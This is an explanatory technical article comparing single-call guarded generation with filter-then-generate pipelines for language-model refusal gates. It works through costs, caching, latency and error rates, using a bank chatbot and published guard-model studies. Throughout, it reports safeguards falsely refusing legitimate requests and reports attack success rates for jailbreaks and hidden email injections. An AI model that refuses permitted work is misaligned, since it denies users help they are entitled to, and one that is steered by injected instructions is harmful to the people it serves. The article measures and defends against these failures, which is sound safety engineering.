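# Single-call guarded generation and filter-then-generate pipelines for language-model safeguards

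## Two ways to place a refusal decision around a language model

A large language model is a program that takes a passage of text and produces a likely continuation. Companies and public bodies build applications on these models, such as a bank's customer chatbot, and almost every application has to refuse some requests. A request may be illegal, or it may fall outside what the operator wants the service to do. The *gate* is the decision to answer or refuse a request, whichever component makes it.

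An operator can place the refusal decision in two ways. In a *filter-then-generate pipeline*, a separate classifier or model call decides whether to refuse the request, and a second call writes the answer if the request passes. In *single-call guarded generation*, one model call makes the decision and writes the answer or the refusal. The choice changes what each request costs and may change how often the decision is correct.

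### What happens in one model call

In a model call, an application sends text to a model and gets text back. Models process text as tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of one. The input tokens are the user's message and everything the operator sends with it, such as standing instructions and earlier turns of the conversation. The output tokens are what the model writes.

*On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) divides a call into a prefill phase and a decode phase. During prefill, the model processes the input tokens in parallel and produces the first output token. During decode, it produces the remaining output tokens one at a time, each computed from all the tokens before it, until a special token marks the end. The first output token depends on the entire input, so the model must process all of it before producing any output, which *From Tokens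 to Layers* (2025) identifies as a source of long waits. A gate therefore can't return even a one-word verdict until the model has processed the full request.

Graphics processors are good at parallel work, which makes prefill efficient. Decoding is less efficient because, for every new token, the processor spends most of its time loading the model's weights and stored intermediate results from memory. *The Cost of Context* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2026) measured the energy use of two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On an optimised server, an output token took about 850 times the energy of an input token when the input was 1,000 tokens long, and about 750 times at 112,000 tokens. The study ran one request at a time, whereas commercial services process many together and share the loading among them, so these ratios don't carry over to prices. Providers do usually charge more for an output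 token than for an input token, but by a far smaller factor.

### One request through both designs

Suppose a customer writes to a bank's chatbot: "Help me make a payslip that shows a higher salary, so that my loan goes through." The bank forbids the chatbot from helping with forged documents.

In the pipeline, the application first sends this message to a classifier, often a *guard model*, which is a language model trained or prompted only to classify requests or responses as allowed or not. The classifier returns a short verdict, such as "unsafe". Ordinary program code then shows the customer a refusal that the bank wrote in advance, and the answering model never receives the message. If the verdict were "safe", the code would make a second call, to the answering model, with the same message and the bank's full instructions.

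In the single-call design, the application sends the message once, to the answering model, along with the bank's rules on what to refuse. The model returns its decision and the text in a single output. The decision may appear in a named field before the answer, in a special first token, or only in the wording ("I can't help with that"). If the request is permitted, the model continues straight to the answer in the same output.

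A request that passes therefore takes two calls in the pipeline and one in the merged design. A refused request takes one call either way, but the pipeline's call may go to a much smaller model. How much merging saves is mostly a matter of counting tokens and seconds. Whether the gate still decides as well when the same model also has to write the answer is an empirical question, and answering it first requires a fair way to measure a gate.

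### False refusals and misses

A second customer writes: "My payslip shows the wrong salary. How do I get it changed before I apply for the loan?" Nearly every important word also fits the forger's request, but this customer only wants an employer to correct a mistake, and the bank would explain how. Refusing this permitted request would be a *false refusal* by the gate, and letting the forger's request through would be a *miss*.

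Safeguards often flag harmless requests that sound harmful. *Exstill* (2026) reports results on PHTest, a set of such requests. The developers' own guard model flagged 9.8% of them, while three public guard models flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. The developers made these measurements themselves, so the ranking deserves some caution. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) paired harmful requests with legitimate ones on the same topic. Its main detectors, which work from a model's internal states, blocked most of the legitimate requests at their preset thresholds. Other classifiers in the study blocked fewer legitimate requests but missed many of the harmful ones.

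Most classifiers compute a score, and the gate refuses anything that scores above a chosen threshold. Guard models that answer in words normally give only a label at a fixed threshold, as *TWGuard* (2026) points out, but one can recover a score from the probability of the first output token. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also refuses more harmless ones. *CT0* (2026) tested a classifier on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless requests, all worded adversarially. At a threshold of 0.3, it caught 88.9% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the harmless ones. At 0.2, it caught 95.5% and wrongly flagged 16.2%. Those false-alarm rates correspond to only 14 and 34 harmless requests, so they are imprecise estimates.

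This is why evaluations of a gate need to report both error rates at a stated threshold. Published work often leaves one out. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) looked at six published defences against instructions hidden in the text a model processes. Three had a usable false-alarm rate, each measured under different conditions, and two had no reported rate.

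### Why a balanced test misleads

Even together, the two rates can mislead a reader who assumes the wrong mix of requests. A gate that refuses 95% of forbidden requests and wrongly refuses 5% of permitted ones is right 95% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of each. Suppose the same gate then receives 100,000 requests, with fewer and fewer violations among them.

| Share of requests that are forbidden | Forbidden and refused | Misses | False refusals | Share of refusals that are correct |
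|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (balanced test) | 47,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 50 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 5 | 4,995 | 2% |

The gate is the same in every row. If *p* is the share of requests that are forbidden, *r* the share of those that the gate refuses and *f* the rate of false refusals, then the share of refusals that are correct is

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

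and when *p* is small, *f* decides almost everything. For half of the refusals to be correct at one violation in a hundred, *f* would have to fall from 5% to just under 1%. Accuracy is no help here either: a "gate" that refuses nothing whatsoever is right about 99% of that traffic.

Test sets made up mostly of violations have the opposite flaw. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) used a Polish benchmark in which 97% of the texts are labelled "crime". A classifier that flags every input for crime and nothing else scores an F1 of 0.910 on it. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are correct. When they fitted their own classifier's thresholds to that benchmark, the classifier flagged every safe text as crime.

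The violation rate depends on the service and on what counts as a violation. *ShareChat* (2025) found toxic user content in 6.8% to 9.7% of publicly shared chatbot conversations, depending on the detector, but "toxic" there includes plain rudeness, which a bank has no need to refuse. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found refusals in about 2.5% of responses in one large set of chat logs and in fewer than 1% in another, WildChat. Because these figures count actual refusals, they are only a rough guide to how often the models should have refused.

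*Bielik Guard* (2026) shows the effect on ordinary traffic, using 3,000 random prompts from Polish users to test several guard models. HerBERT-PL-Guard wrongly flagged 4.70% of the permitted prompts, close to the 5% in the example above, and fewer than a third of its flags were correct. Two other guards wrongly flagged about 17%, and Bielik Guard itself wrongly flagged 0.63%. The comparison comes from Bielik Guard's developers, and annotators judged each guard by its own list of forbidden categories, so the guards were not all doing quite the same task.

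Even a very low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than there are attacks. *Escalate or Close* (2026) considers a web service that receives ten million requests a day, one in a thousand of them an attack. One of its classifiers would raise 30,969 false alarms a day, which is about 0.3% of the harmless traffic and three times the number of attacks. One sensible response is to first fix how often ordinary users are refused, and then compare how many attacks get through. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) does this by setting its classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations and then measuring how many attacks succeed.

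### Input checks, output checks and the model's own refusals

The classifier in the payslip example is an input check, since it works on the request alone. An *output check* classifies the answer during or after generation. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA, an input check that blocks a request early saves the cost of running the main model. It adds that an output check can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request, but the application may have to hold the text back until the check is done.

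The answering model behind a filter may also refuse by itself, because developers train most chat models to decline harmful requests. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, distinguish this training from external guardrails and note that an attack succeeds only if it gets past both. Anyone who measures a pipeline therefore has to determine which part refused. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, did this by counting the filter's fixed refusal message separately from refusals in the model's own words. They sent sets of 100 disguised harmful requests through a guard model to two answering models. The guard blocked 28 to 30 of each hundred, and the answering models refused another 34 to 44 by themselves, which a combined total would have credited to the guard.

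The two designs are awkward to compare because a pipeline can use both the filter's decision and the answering model's safety training, while a single call without an outside check relies on the answering model alone, even if the operator adds instructions or extra training.

Trained refusals have also become less clear-cut. Older training taught the model to judge the intent of a request and then comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes training that instead rewards a safe and helpful answer. A model trained this way might decline to make the payslip but explain what to do when income is too low for a loan, and people may disagree about whether that counts as a refusal.

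### Guard models and self-checks since 2023

Separate guard models grew out of tools for moderating online content. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) argued that those tools suited chatbots badly, since each enforced one fixed policy and none treated classifying a user's message and classifying an assistant's reply as different tasks. Meta's in-house testers labelled 13,997 prompts and responses. About half of the prompts were safe, which is a reasonable mix for training a classifier but very different from the traffic a deployed guard receives. The team fine-tuned a general language model with 7 billion parameters on three quarters of the set and kept the rest for evaluation. The operator lists the forbidden categories in the guard's input and can change them. The guard outputs either "safe" or "unsafe" followed by the violated categories.

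In the same year, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Self Defense*, tried the idea without any training. They gave a finished response to the same model or another one in a new call and asked whether the text was harmful. Each model supplied 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses. When Llama 2 checked its own responses, it caught 96% of the harmful ones with the question before the text and 98% with the question after it. The same change in order cut its false alarm rate from 42% to 9%. With the question first, the harmless responses it flagged included one to "Steps to open a spreadsheet". GPT-3.5 raised no false alarms in either order. The method can use one model to both generate and check a response, but it still needs two calls, so it is an output check rather than single-call guarded generation.

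By 2026, guard models had specialized in several ways. *UniGuard* (2026) compares guards for prompts and responses, guards for agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps), and guards trained to detect violations of a given policy. *SingGuard* (2026) handles images as well as text and applies rules supplied at the time of use, so one operator can allow content that another forbids. *TRACE* (2026) tests 18 guards on prompts, final responses, and the reasoning that some models write out before they answer.

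Guards also differ in how many tokens they generate before the gate can act. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 generated about 3 tokens and took 29 milliseconds per input, with an F1 score of 68.8 out of 100 on requests. GuardReasoner-8B, which writes out its reasons before the label, generated 285 tokens, took 792 milliseconds and scored 81.0. Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B scored higher still with much shorter output, reaching 83.7 under the more lenient reading of its labels with 12 tokens and 54 milliseconds.

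## What each design costs in calls, money and waiting time

If the filter refuses a share *r* of requests, the filter-then-generate pipeline averages 2 − *r* calls per request, because a request that passes takes two calls and a refused one takes one. The single-call design makes one call per request. At a refusal rate of 5%, the pipeline averages 1.95 calls, so merging the filter with the answer removes 49% of the calls. The total cost falls by much less, and rises if the filter is cheap enough, because the pipeline's two calls can differ greatly in price.

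### When one call is cheaper

Suppose that both designs refuse exactly the same requests, and that the pipeline's refusals are canned texts, which cost nothing to produce. Write *F* for the price of one filter call, and *a* and *b* for the answering model's prices per input token and per output token. The answering model's normal input consists of *s* tokens of standing instructions and *n* tokens of everything else, such as the customer's message and the earlier conversation. An answer takes *m* tokens. The average request then costs the pipeline

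*F* + (1 − *r*)(*a*(*s* + *n*) + *bm*)

The single call has no *F*, but it has some costs of its own. The operator adds *i* tokens of instructions on what to refuse, and the model writes *g* tokens to record its decision. A refused request still takes up the model's full input, and the model has to write the refusal itself, in *k* tokens. The average request costs

*a*(*s* + *n* + *i*) + *bg* + (1 − *r*)*bm* + *rbk*

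Both expressions contain (1 − *r*)*bm*, the cost of writing the answers, so it cancels. One call is cheaper exactly when

*F* > *ai* + *bg* + *r*(*a*(*s* + *n*) + *bk*)

The right-hand side is the cost of the merged gate. The operator pays *ai* + *bg* on every request. The term multiplied by *r* applies only to refusals, when the expensive model processes a request that a filter would have stopped and then writes the refusal. The length of the answers doesn't affect which design is cheaper, but it does affect the difference as a share of the bill.

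### A worked example

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* lists the model's price as $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The token counts below are illustrative. The bank's chatbot has 1,000 tokens of standing instructions, and a typical request adds 1,000 tokens of conversation. An answer takes 500 tokens. In the merged design, the bank adds 200 tokens of refusal rules, the decision takes 10 tokens, and a refusal takes 50. In the pipeline, the filter reads 1,500 tokens (the conversation plus 500 tokens of rules) and writes a 10-token verdict. The gate refuses 5% of requests.

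If the bank uses Opus 5.5 for both calls, the filter costs $0.0060 for its input and $0.0002 for its output, so *F* is $0.0062. The answering call costs $0.018, and 95% of requests reach it, so it adds $0.0171 per request on average. The pipeline's average total is $0.0233 per request.

In the single-call design, the 2,200 input tokens cost $0.0088 and the decision costs $0.0002. Averaged over all requests, answers add $0.0095 and refusals $0.00005, for a total of $0.01855 per request. This design makes 49% fewer calls than the filter-then-generate pipeline and costs 20% less. If answers were 2,000 tokens long instead of 500, it would still save $0.00475 per request, but that would be only 9% of the pipeline's cost.

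If the filter is instead a small guard model at one-twentieth of the price, *F* drops to $0.00031 and the pipeline costs about $0.0174 per request, 6% less than the single call. The pipeline is cheaper than the single call whenever *F* is below $0.00145, which is 23% of what the same-model filter costs.

Real models are priced on both sides of this break-even point, and one is almost exactly at it. Anthropic charges half as much for Claude Sonnet 5.5 as for Opus 5.5, and a quarter as much for Claude Haiku 4.5. With Sonnet as the filter, the pipeline costs $0.0202 per request, which is more than the single call. With Haiku it costs $0.01865, only a hundredth of a cent more than the single call, so a slightly shorter set of filter rules would make the pipeline cheaper. The table shows the cost of a thousand requests for different shares of refused requests.

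| Share refused | Single call | Pipeline, filter at full price | Pipeline, filter at a quarter of the price | Pipeline, filter at a twentieth of the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $19.00 | $24.20 | $19.55 | $18.31 |
| 5% | $18.55 | $23.30 | $18.65 | $17.41 |
| 20% | $17.20 | $20.60 | $15.95 | $14.71 |
| 60% | $13.60 | $13.40 | $8.75 | $7.51 |

A higher refusal rate favours the pipeline, because each refused request skips the expensive call. With a full-price filter, the gate would have to refuse about 58% of all requests before the pipeline became cheaper. With a quarter-price filter, 6% is enough. With the cheapest filter, the pipeline costs less even if the gate refuses nothing, because the filter adds $0.00031 per request, while the merged gate's extra instructions and decision tokens add $0.001. Ordinary chat services probably belong near the top of the table, because the chat logs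 mentioned earlier contained refusals in about 2.5% of responses or fewer.

tianpan.co's *The Guardrail Tax* estimates that a well-designed set of checks can cost under a couple of percent of the spending on the main model. It offers no measurements, but the estimate agrees with the example, where the small filter costs 1.8% of what the bank pays for answers. An activation probe, which reads internal states that the answering model computes anyway, would push *F* lower still.

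Many operators would leave the refusal rules in the answering model's instructions as a backup even with a filter in front, contrary to the comparison's assumption. Then *i* is zero, and the break-even price of a filter falls to $0.00065. The comparison also assumes that the gate writes only ten tokens. If it writes 100 tokens of reasons before deciding, they cost $0.002 per request in the merged design, at the answering model's output price, and $0.0001 in the small filter. An operator who wants the gate to reason at length therefore has a financial reason to keep it in a separate, cheaper model.

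### What prompt caching changes

An application sends the same standing instructions with every request. With prompt caching, the provider stores the results of processing those instructions and reuses them. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a new request must match the stored text exactly from the beginning up to a marked point. The stored copy expires after five minutes unless another request uses it, which renews it for free. Storing it costs 1.25 times the normal input price. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic lists the price of reading it back as 0.05 times the normal price, or $0.20 per million tokens.

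In the example, the bank can cache and reuse its standing instructions, including the merged gate's 200 tokens of refusal rules, but not the customer's new message. The minimum length for caching depends on the model, and the lowest in Anthropic's documentation is 1,024 tokens. The bank's 1,000 tokens of instructions fall just short, so suppose it pads them slightly. The filter's 500 tokens of rules are too short to be worth padding.

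On a busy service, where nearly every request reuses a stored copy, the single call now costs $0.01399. The pipeline costs $0.01969 with a full-price filter, so the saving from merging grows from 20% to 29%. With the small filter, the pipeline costs $0.01380, only 1% less than the single call. The break-even value of *F* drops from $0.00145 to $0.0005, about a twelfth of the same-model filter's price, because repeating the merged gate's rules now costs almost nothing. With a Haiku-priced filter, the pipeline previously cost nearly the same as the single call, but it is now clearly more expensive at $0.01504.

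A pipeline that uses one model for both calls can recover part of this. The filter call would begin with the same standing instructions from the bank and the same customer conversation as the answering call, and put the gate question at the end. The answering call could then read the whole conversation from the cache. With a 200-token gate question, each request costs about $0.0161, still more than the single call but well below $0.01969. However, the filter then has to work under instructions written for the answering model. Some settings must also match in both calls, because changing the model's thinking settings discards the cached messages.

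Caching may raise costs on a service with little traffic. If more than five minutes pass between requests, every request incurs the surcharge for storing the instructions and none gets the discount. Anthropic also offers a one-hour cache lifetime, but storage then costs twice the normal input price.

### Waiting for the first word

Chatbot users usually notice the wait before text appears more than the total response time. In a serial pipeline, the answering model starts only after the filter finishes, so the filter's full running time adds to that wait. tianpan.co gives the example of a classifier that delays every answer by 200 milliseconds.

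The single call avoids this delay, but if the model writes its decision before the answer, the customer waits for those tokens. If each token after the first takes 0.02 seconds, ten decision tokens delay the answer by 0.2 seconds, as much as the 200-millisecond classifier. There is no added delay if the model conveys its decision only through the wording of its reply.

The comparison of waiting time, like that of cost, depends on the filter. In the REALGUARD measurements, Llama Guard 3 took 29 milliseconds per input, which would delay the first word less than ten decision tokens would. GuardReasoner-8B took 792 milliseconds, which would more than double the wait. A separate filter call to the answering model, with a ten-token verdict, would take about 0.8 seconds on the assumptions above. The customer would then see the first word after 1.4 seconds, compared with 0.8 seconds in the merged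 design.

When the gate refuses a request, however, the serial pipeline can show its canned refusal as soon as the verdict arrives, often before the answering model would have produced its first token.

### Running the filter in parallel

The application can also start both calls at once. It holds back the answer until the filter has finished, then either releases it or throws it away. The customer waits for the filter's verdict or the answer's first token, whichever comes later, so the filter adds no delay if it finishes before the first token arrives.

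In exchange, the operator pays for answers that are discarded. Every request now takes two calls, and the extra cost compared with the serial pipeline is at most *r*(*a*(*s* + *n*) + *bm*). In the uncached example that is $0.0009 per request, or less if the application cancels the discarded answer as soon as the verdict arrives. Even if the bank pays for every discarded answer in full, the small filter running in parallel brings its cost to $0.0183 per request, slightly below the single call's $0.01855. The parallel design is also faster than the single call if the filter's verdict comes early enough. With caching, the single call is cheaper by about 4%.

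Parallel filtering can cost more than twice as much as serial filtering during an attack. If forbidden requests make up 60% of the traffic, the serial pipeline with the small filter costs $0.0075 per request, because most requests never reach the expensive model. The parallel version still costs up to $0.0183 per request.

*SELFDEFEND* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of this design, which ran two instances of a model side by side. One answered the user's request normally while the system stored its output. The other received the request inside a detection prompt and had to quote any part that broke its safety policies, or write "No" if there was none. The system released the stored answer if the second instance wrote "No", and otherwise returned a standard refusal that named the offending part. In a variant of the prompt, the model first summarised the request's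 real intent in one sentence and then judged the summary.

The team tested both prompts with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using the same model to answer and to check. With the quoting prompt on GPT-4, the average attack success rate over ten kinds of attack fell from about 32% to 5%. The team measured most of these rates by searching the replies for refusal phrases. The share of 805 ordinary prompts that received an answer fell from 97.3% to 94.6%, so the check also blocked some legitimate requests. GPT-3.5 benefited greatly only with the intent prompt. When asked only to quote the harmful part, its check let through a larger share of most kinds of attack than the model answered without a check.

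In three of the four combinations of model and prompt, more than 95% of ordinary prompts had no extra delay. With GPT-3.5 and the intent prompt, about 80% had none. These figures understate the wait for users of a chatbot that streams its text. Wang and colleagues subtracted the time the answering model took by itself from the total time with the defence, so a checker that finished just before the end of the answer would count as adding no delay. A user would still have waited for the verdict before seeing the first word. However, the 128-token limit on answers made extra delays more likely, because a longer answer would have given the checker more time to finish before the answer did.

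The extra delay was longer for attacks, averaging 0.06 seconds for GPT-3.5 and 0.35 seconds for GPT-4. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is GPT-4's own refusals, which are short and finish before the checker does. They later trained smaller checkers from Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter open model, on GPT-4's verdicts about 38,961 prompts. These checkers added an average of at most 0.01 seconds for ordinary prompts and cut the longest average delay for any type of attack from 1.56 to 0.39 seconds.

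### Output checks that hold back the text

An output check that needs the complete answer delays the user far more than an input check does. At 0.02 seconds per token, a 500-token answer takes about ten seconds to write. Users normally start reading within a fraction of a second, but with this check the screen stays empty for the whole ten seconds. The total time hardly changes, but according to tianpan.co, users complain that the product has become slower.

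One compromise is to check the answer in pieces. The application holds back each sentence or two until the checker passes them, then shows them to the user. NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA, supports this. The delay shrinks to roughly the time it takes to generate one piece, and the application can stop a bad answer midway without paying for the rest, although the user will already have read the pieces that passed.

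Output checks also add calls. A pipeline with a filter before the answer and one complete check after it averages 3 − 2*r* calls per request, where *r* is the share of requests that the input filter stops. Single-call guarded generation with the same output check makes 2 calls per request, or a little less on average if the application skips the check on refusals.

In March 2026, zihaoliu's *Quantifying the Safety Tax* compared such a three-step arrangement, built with NeMo Guardrails, to a plain call to Claude Sonnet 4.5 with safety rules in its instructions. Each configuration received 500 prompts, half of them attacks. The guarded version used an average of 1,084 tokens per request, 65% more than the plain call's 656. The increase would probably be larger on ordinary traffic, because the input check could stop attacks early.

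The median delay rose by 443 milliseconds, or 6.8%, which was not statistically significant. Harmless requests took roughly 600 to 960 milliseconds longer, while direct attacks finished sooner than with the plain call (1,638 milliseconds against 1,756) because the filter stopped them before the main model started. A third configuration, in which the model declared in a field of its answer whether the request was safe, was 261 milliseconds faster than the plain call at the median, but this difference was not significant either. The test sent one request at a time with 40-second pauses. In a live service that sends many requests at once, the additional calls would use up the provider's rate limits sooner.

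The three-step arrangement used more tokens, but it reduced the success rate of instructions hidden in emails from 28.9% with the plain call to 10.5%. There was almost no room to improve on direct harmful requests, because the plain call already refused 108 of 110.

### Measured call counts

Published studies rarely report how many calls a design makes, and the counts they do report depend heavily on the test prompts. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 1.614 calls per input for a two-stage system built on Llama 3.1. That system has no filter in front, so the model first responds as usual. If a simple rule flags the response as a bare refusal ("I can't help with that"), the system makes a second call to have the model rewrite it with a safe suggestion.

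Each refusal therefore adds a call here but saves one in a filter-then-generate pipeline. The figure of 1.614 calls per request means about 61% of the inputs triggered a rewrite, which is unsurprising for a test made up of harmful prompts. If 2% of ordinary requests ended in a bare refusal, the second stage would add only 0.02 calls per request, for an average of 1.02.

Kwon and colleagues compared this two-stage system with their own method, which uses a single call and adjusts the model's internal states during generation. The single-call method both refused and offered an alternative in 62% to 92% of responses, depending on the benchmark, while the two-stage system did so in 65% to 92%. The two-stage system did better on three of the four benchmarks and equally well on the other. The largest gap was on AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful instructions, where it scored 89.8% against 79.0%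 for the single-call method. The extra call therefore improved the refusals, although it did not decide what to refuse.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, studied a setup much closer to the bank's pipeline. Jev is a model that returns a probability in answer to a developer's question, in this case whether a request is harmful. They placed Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, behind Jev and limited it to 120 tokens per response. The 970 test prompts were 520 from AdvBench and 450 from XSTest, which contains 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that sound dangerous.

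The comparison covered three arrangements. In the first, the language model received every prompt directly. In the second, an input gate blocked every prompt that scored 0.5 or more. In the third, a tiered gate blocked prompts that scored 0.9 or more and passed those below 0.3 without further checks. For scores in between, the model wrote a response, and Jev then scored that response without the request and blocked it at 0.5 or more.

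The number of calls can be worked out from the outcomes the study reports at each stage. The input gate blocked 722 prompts, so the language model had to respond to 248. The tiered gate blocked 662, so the model had to respond to 308, and 79 of those responses needed review.

| | Model alone | Input gate | Tiered gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts answered (of 720) | 527 (73.2%) | 17 (2.4%) | 40 (5.6%) |
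| Safe prompts refused (of 250) | 3 (1.2%) | 27 (10.8%) | 10 (4.0%) |
| Total calls for 970 prompts | 970 | 1,218 | 1,357 |
| Calls per prompt | 1.00 | 1.26 | 1.40 |
| Calls per prompt, safe prompts only | 1.00 | 1.90 | 2.17 |

The averages over all prompts are low because about three quarters of the test set is harmful. On the safe prompts alone, the input gate averages 1.90 calls and the tiered gate 2.17. Real traffic would probably need fewer reviews than these safe prompts, since most ordinary requests don't sound dangerous and would score below 0.3.

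A single threshold can make the same trade as the tiered gate, accepting a few more misses for far fewer false refusals. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari raised the input gate's threshold to 0.765, it refused 4.0% of the safe prompts, the same share as the tiered gate. Only 4.6% of the harmful prompts got an answer, compared with 5.6% for the tiered gate, and no output reviews were needed. After they retuned the tiered gate's thresholds as well, its share of harmful prompts answered fell to 3.9%, with output reviews for 3.0% of the prompts. However, they fitted these thresholds to the same prompts they used to score them. When they chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested on the rest, the two gates performed identically, and the tiered gate's chosen settings involved no output review.

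With the original thresholds, the review stage blocked 13 responses. One of the researchers read them and found that six were safe.

The other numbers have limits too. The researchers reconstructed all three arrangements from stored responses and scores, and they didn't measure waiting time or cost. They identified refusals by searching for 14 phrases and counted anything else that reached the user as an answer. They checked 40 of these "answers" to harmful prompts by hand and found that six were safe. The small Qwen model also refused very little by itself, so a filter had more to catch than it would with a model that had stronger safety training. Because the model working alone made no separate gate decision, the study can't show how a merged gate would have done on the same prompts.

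## One structured call with a decision field before the answer

In the simplest single-call design, the model answers or declines in free text. The application then has to detect refusals by searching the reply for phrases such as "I can't help with that", and it will sometimes get this wrong. With *structured output*, the model has to follow a fixed format with named fields, one of which can hold the gate decision. Ordinary code can read that field without interpreting prose.

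### The schema and the code that reads it

The usual format is JSON, a plain-text notation for named values. A schema lists the fields and the values that each may take. The bank's chatbot could use this one:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "decision": {"type": "string", "enum": ["answer", "refuse"]},
    "category": {"type": "string",
                 "enum": ["none", "forged_documents", "other_fraud", "off_topic"]},
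    "reason":   {"type": ["string", "null"]},
    "answer":   {"type": ["string", "null"]}
  },
  "required": ["decision", "category", "reason", "answer"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The model fills in the fields from top to bottom. For the customer who wants a payslip with a higher salary, it should return:

```json
{"decision": "refuse", "category": "forged_documents", "reason": null, "answer": null}
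```

For the customer whose payslip is wrong, the decision would be "answer", the category "none", and the last field would contain the advice. The category shows which of the bank's rules the model applied. The reason field is for staff who review refusals. An operator who doesn't need it can have the model write `null` (empty) there.

Customers never see this object. The application reads it and chooses what to show:

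```python
def text_to_show(result):
    if result.provider_refused:
        return STANDARD_REFUSAL
    if not result.valid:
        return TRY_AGAIN
    if result.decision == "refuse":
        return STANDARD_REFUSAL
    return result.answer
```

If the model writes "refuse" and then produces the forged payslip anyway, this code discards the payslip. The bank supplies the refusal text, so the model doesn't need the 50 tokens that the cost example allowed for it. But the field names and punctuation take up about 15 tokens before the answer starts, five more than in the example, which delays the first word by a tenth of a second.

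### How constrained decoding enforces the schema

An operator can describe the schema in the instructions and rely on the model to follow it, or use *constrained decoding*, in which the software that runs the model blocks any output that does not fit the schema. Red Hat explained the method in a 2025 guide to vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token it could write next. The software tracks how far the output has progressed through the schema, masks the tokens that would be invalid at that point, and selects the next token from the rest.

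Suppose the output so far is `{"decision": "` and the model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.30 and "answer" a probability of 0.10. The other 0.60 belongs to tokens that would start something else, such as "unclear". The mask removes them, and the software rescales what is left. If *V* is the set of valid tokens, a valid token *t* with original probability *p*(*t*) ends up with

*p*(*t*) / Σ *p*(*u*), summed over all *u* in *V*

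so "refuse" rises to 0.75 and "answer" to 0.25. The result would be exactly the same if the original probabilities had been 0.003 and 0.001. The model would then have been almost certain to write something else, but the application would still receive a perfectly formed verdict.

Enforcing a format added only marginally to the time per output token in Red Hat's tests, where many requests shared a small set of schemas. vLLM can also enforce a format on just part of the output, so the bank could constrain the decision and let the model write the answer as ordinary text.

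### Why the decision comes first

A model computes each token from the ones before it, so a decision at the start of the output influences the answer but isn't influenced by it. The application can also read the decision while the model is still writing. If the decision is "refuse", the application can cancel the call and pay for no further output. If it is "answer", the application can send the text to the customer as it arrives.

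If the decision comes last, the model judges a finished answer and might catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request, as an output check can. But the bank pays for every answer it throws away, at $0.01 per 500-token answer in the cost example. The delay is a bigger problem, because the application must hold every answer for about ten seconds until the decision arrives.

JSON attaches no meaning to the order of fields, so the order depends on the provider. In the Google developer forum thread *Does Gemini OpenAI-Compatible Mode Structured Outputs Preserve Key Ordering?*, yiling asked about Gemini's OpenAI-compatible mode because the documentation didn't cover this. Another user tried an example and replied that the order is preserved. An operator who depends on an early stop should probably run the same check.

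Guard models provide some evidence about field order, although they only classify text and don't write the customer's answer. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a guard with 4 billion parameters to check another model's response sentence by sentence. The guard first writes "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe", and then gives its evidence: the type of response, the risk level and any violated categories. They chose this order so that the application can act on the verdict before reading the rest.

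SentGuard checks each piece of text while the answering model writes the next one. In a simulation with 16 pieces per response and 36 milliseconds per check, this added 36 milliseconds in total at speeds of up to 160 tokens per second. Pausing the answering model for every check would have added 576 milliseconds. SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones, averaged over five test sets. Yu and colleagues didn't train a version that gives the evidence first, so we can't tell from these results whether the order affects accuracy.

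### Writing a reason before the decision

A reason can influence the decision, rather than just explain it, only if the model writes the reason first, and the customer has to wait while it does. At the speed assumed earlier, a 100-token reason delays the first word of the answer by two seconds, even for the 95% of requests that the gate lets through.

In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) compared both orders in a guard model made by their company, FutureAGI. They started from Gemma-3n, a small model from Google, and trained four versions for each of four kinds of violation. One version wrote only a label, one wrote the label and then an explanation, and the other two reasoned before giving the label. The table shows each version's F1 scores for detecting violations in text. "Prompt injection" means text that tries to override a model's instructions.

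| Output of the guard | Toxicity | Sexism | Data privacy | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 82.7 | 92.7 | 69.3 | 96.6 |
| Label, then explanation | 79.6 | 95.0 | 74.7 | 94.8 |
| Reasoning, then label | 78.2 | 89.9 | 61.2 | 94.1 |
| Reasoning, label, explanation | 79.7 | 89.0 | 62.9 | 94.2 |

Both versions that reasoned first did worse than the label-only version in every column. After reading some of the outputs, Avinash and colleagues suspected that the model "overthinks" and reaches speculative conclusions. More surprisingly, adding an explanation *after* the label improved the scores for sexism and privacy. The explanation can't affect a label that the model has already written, so any real benefit must come from training on explanations. The improvement could also be chance, at least for privacy, where the test contained only 121 violations.

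They also measured the time from submitting a text to receiving the complete label. The median was 65 milliseconds for the version that puts the explanation after the label, compared with 653 milliseconds for the full output. In production, the application acts on the label immediately and stores the explanation when it arrives. A merged call with the decision first works much like this, except that the label is followed by the customer's answer.

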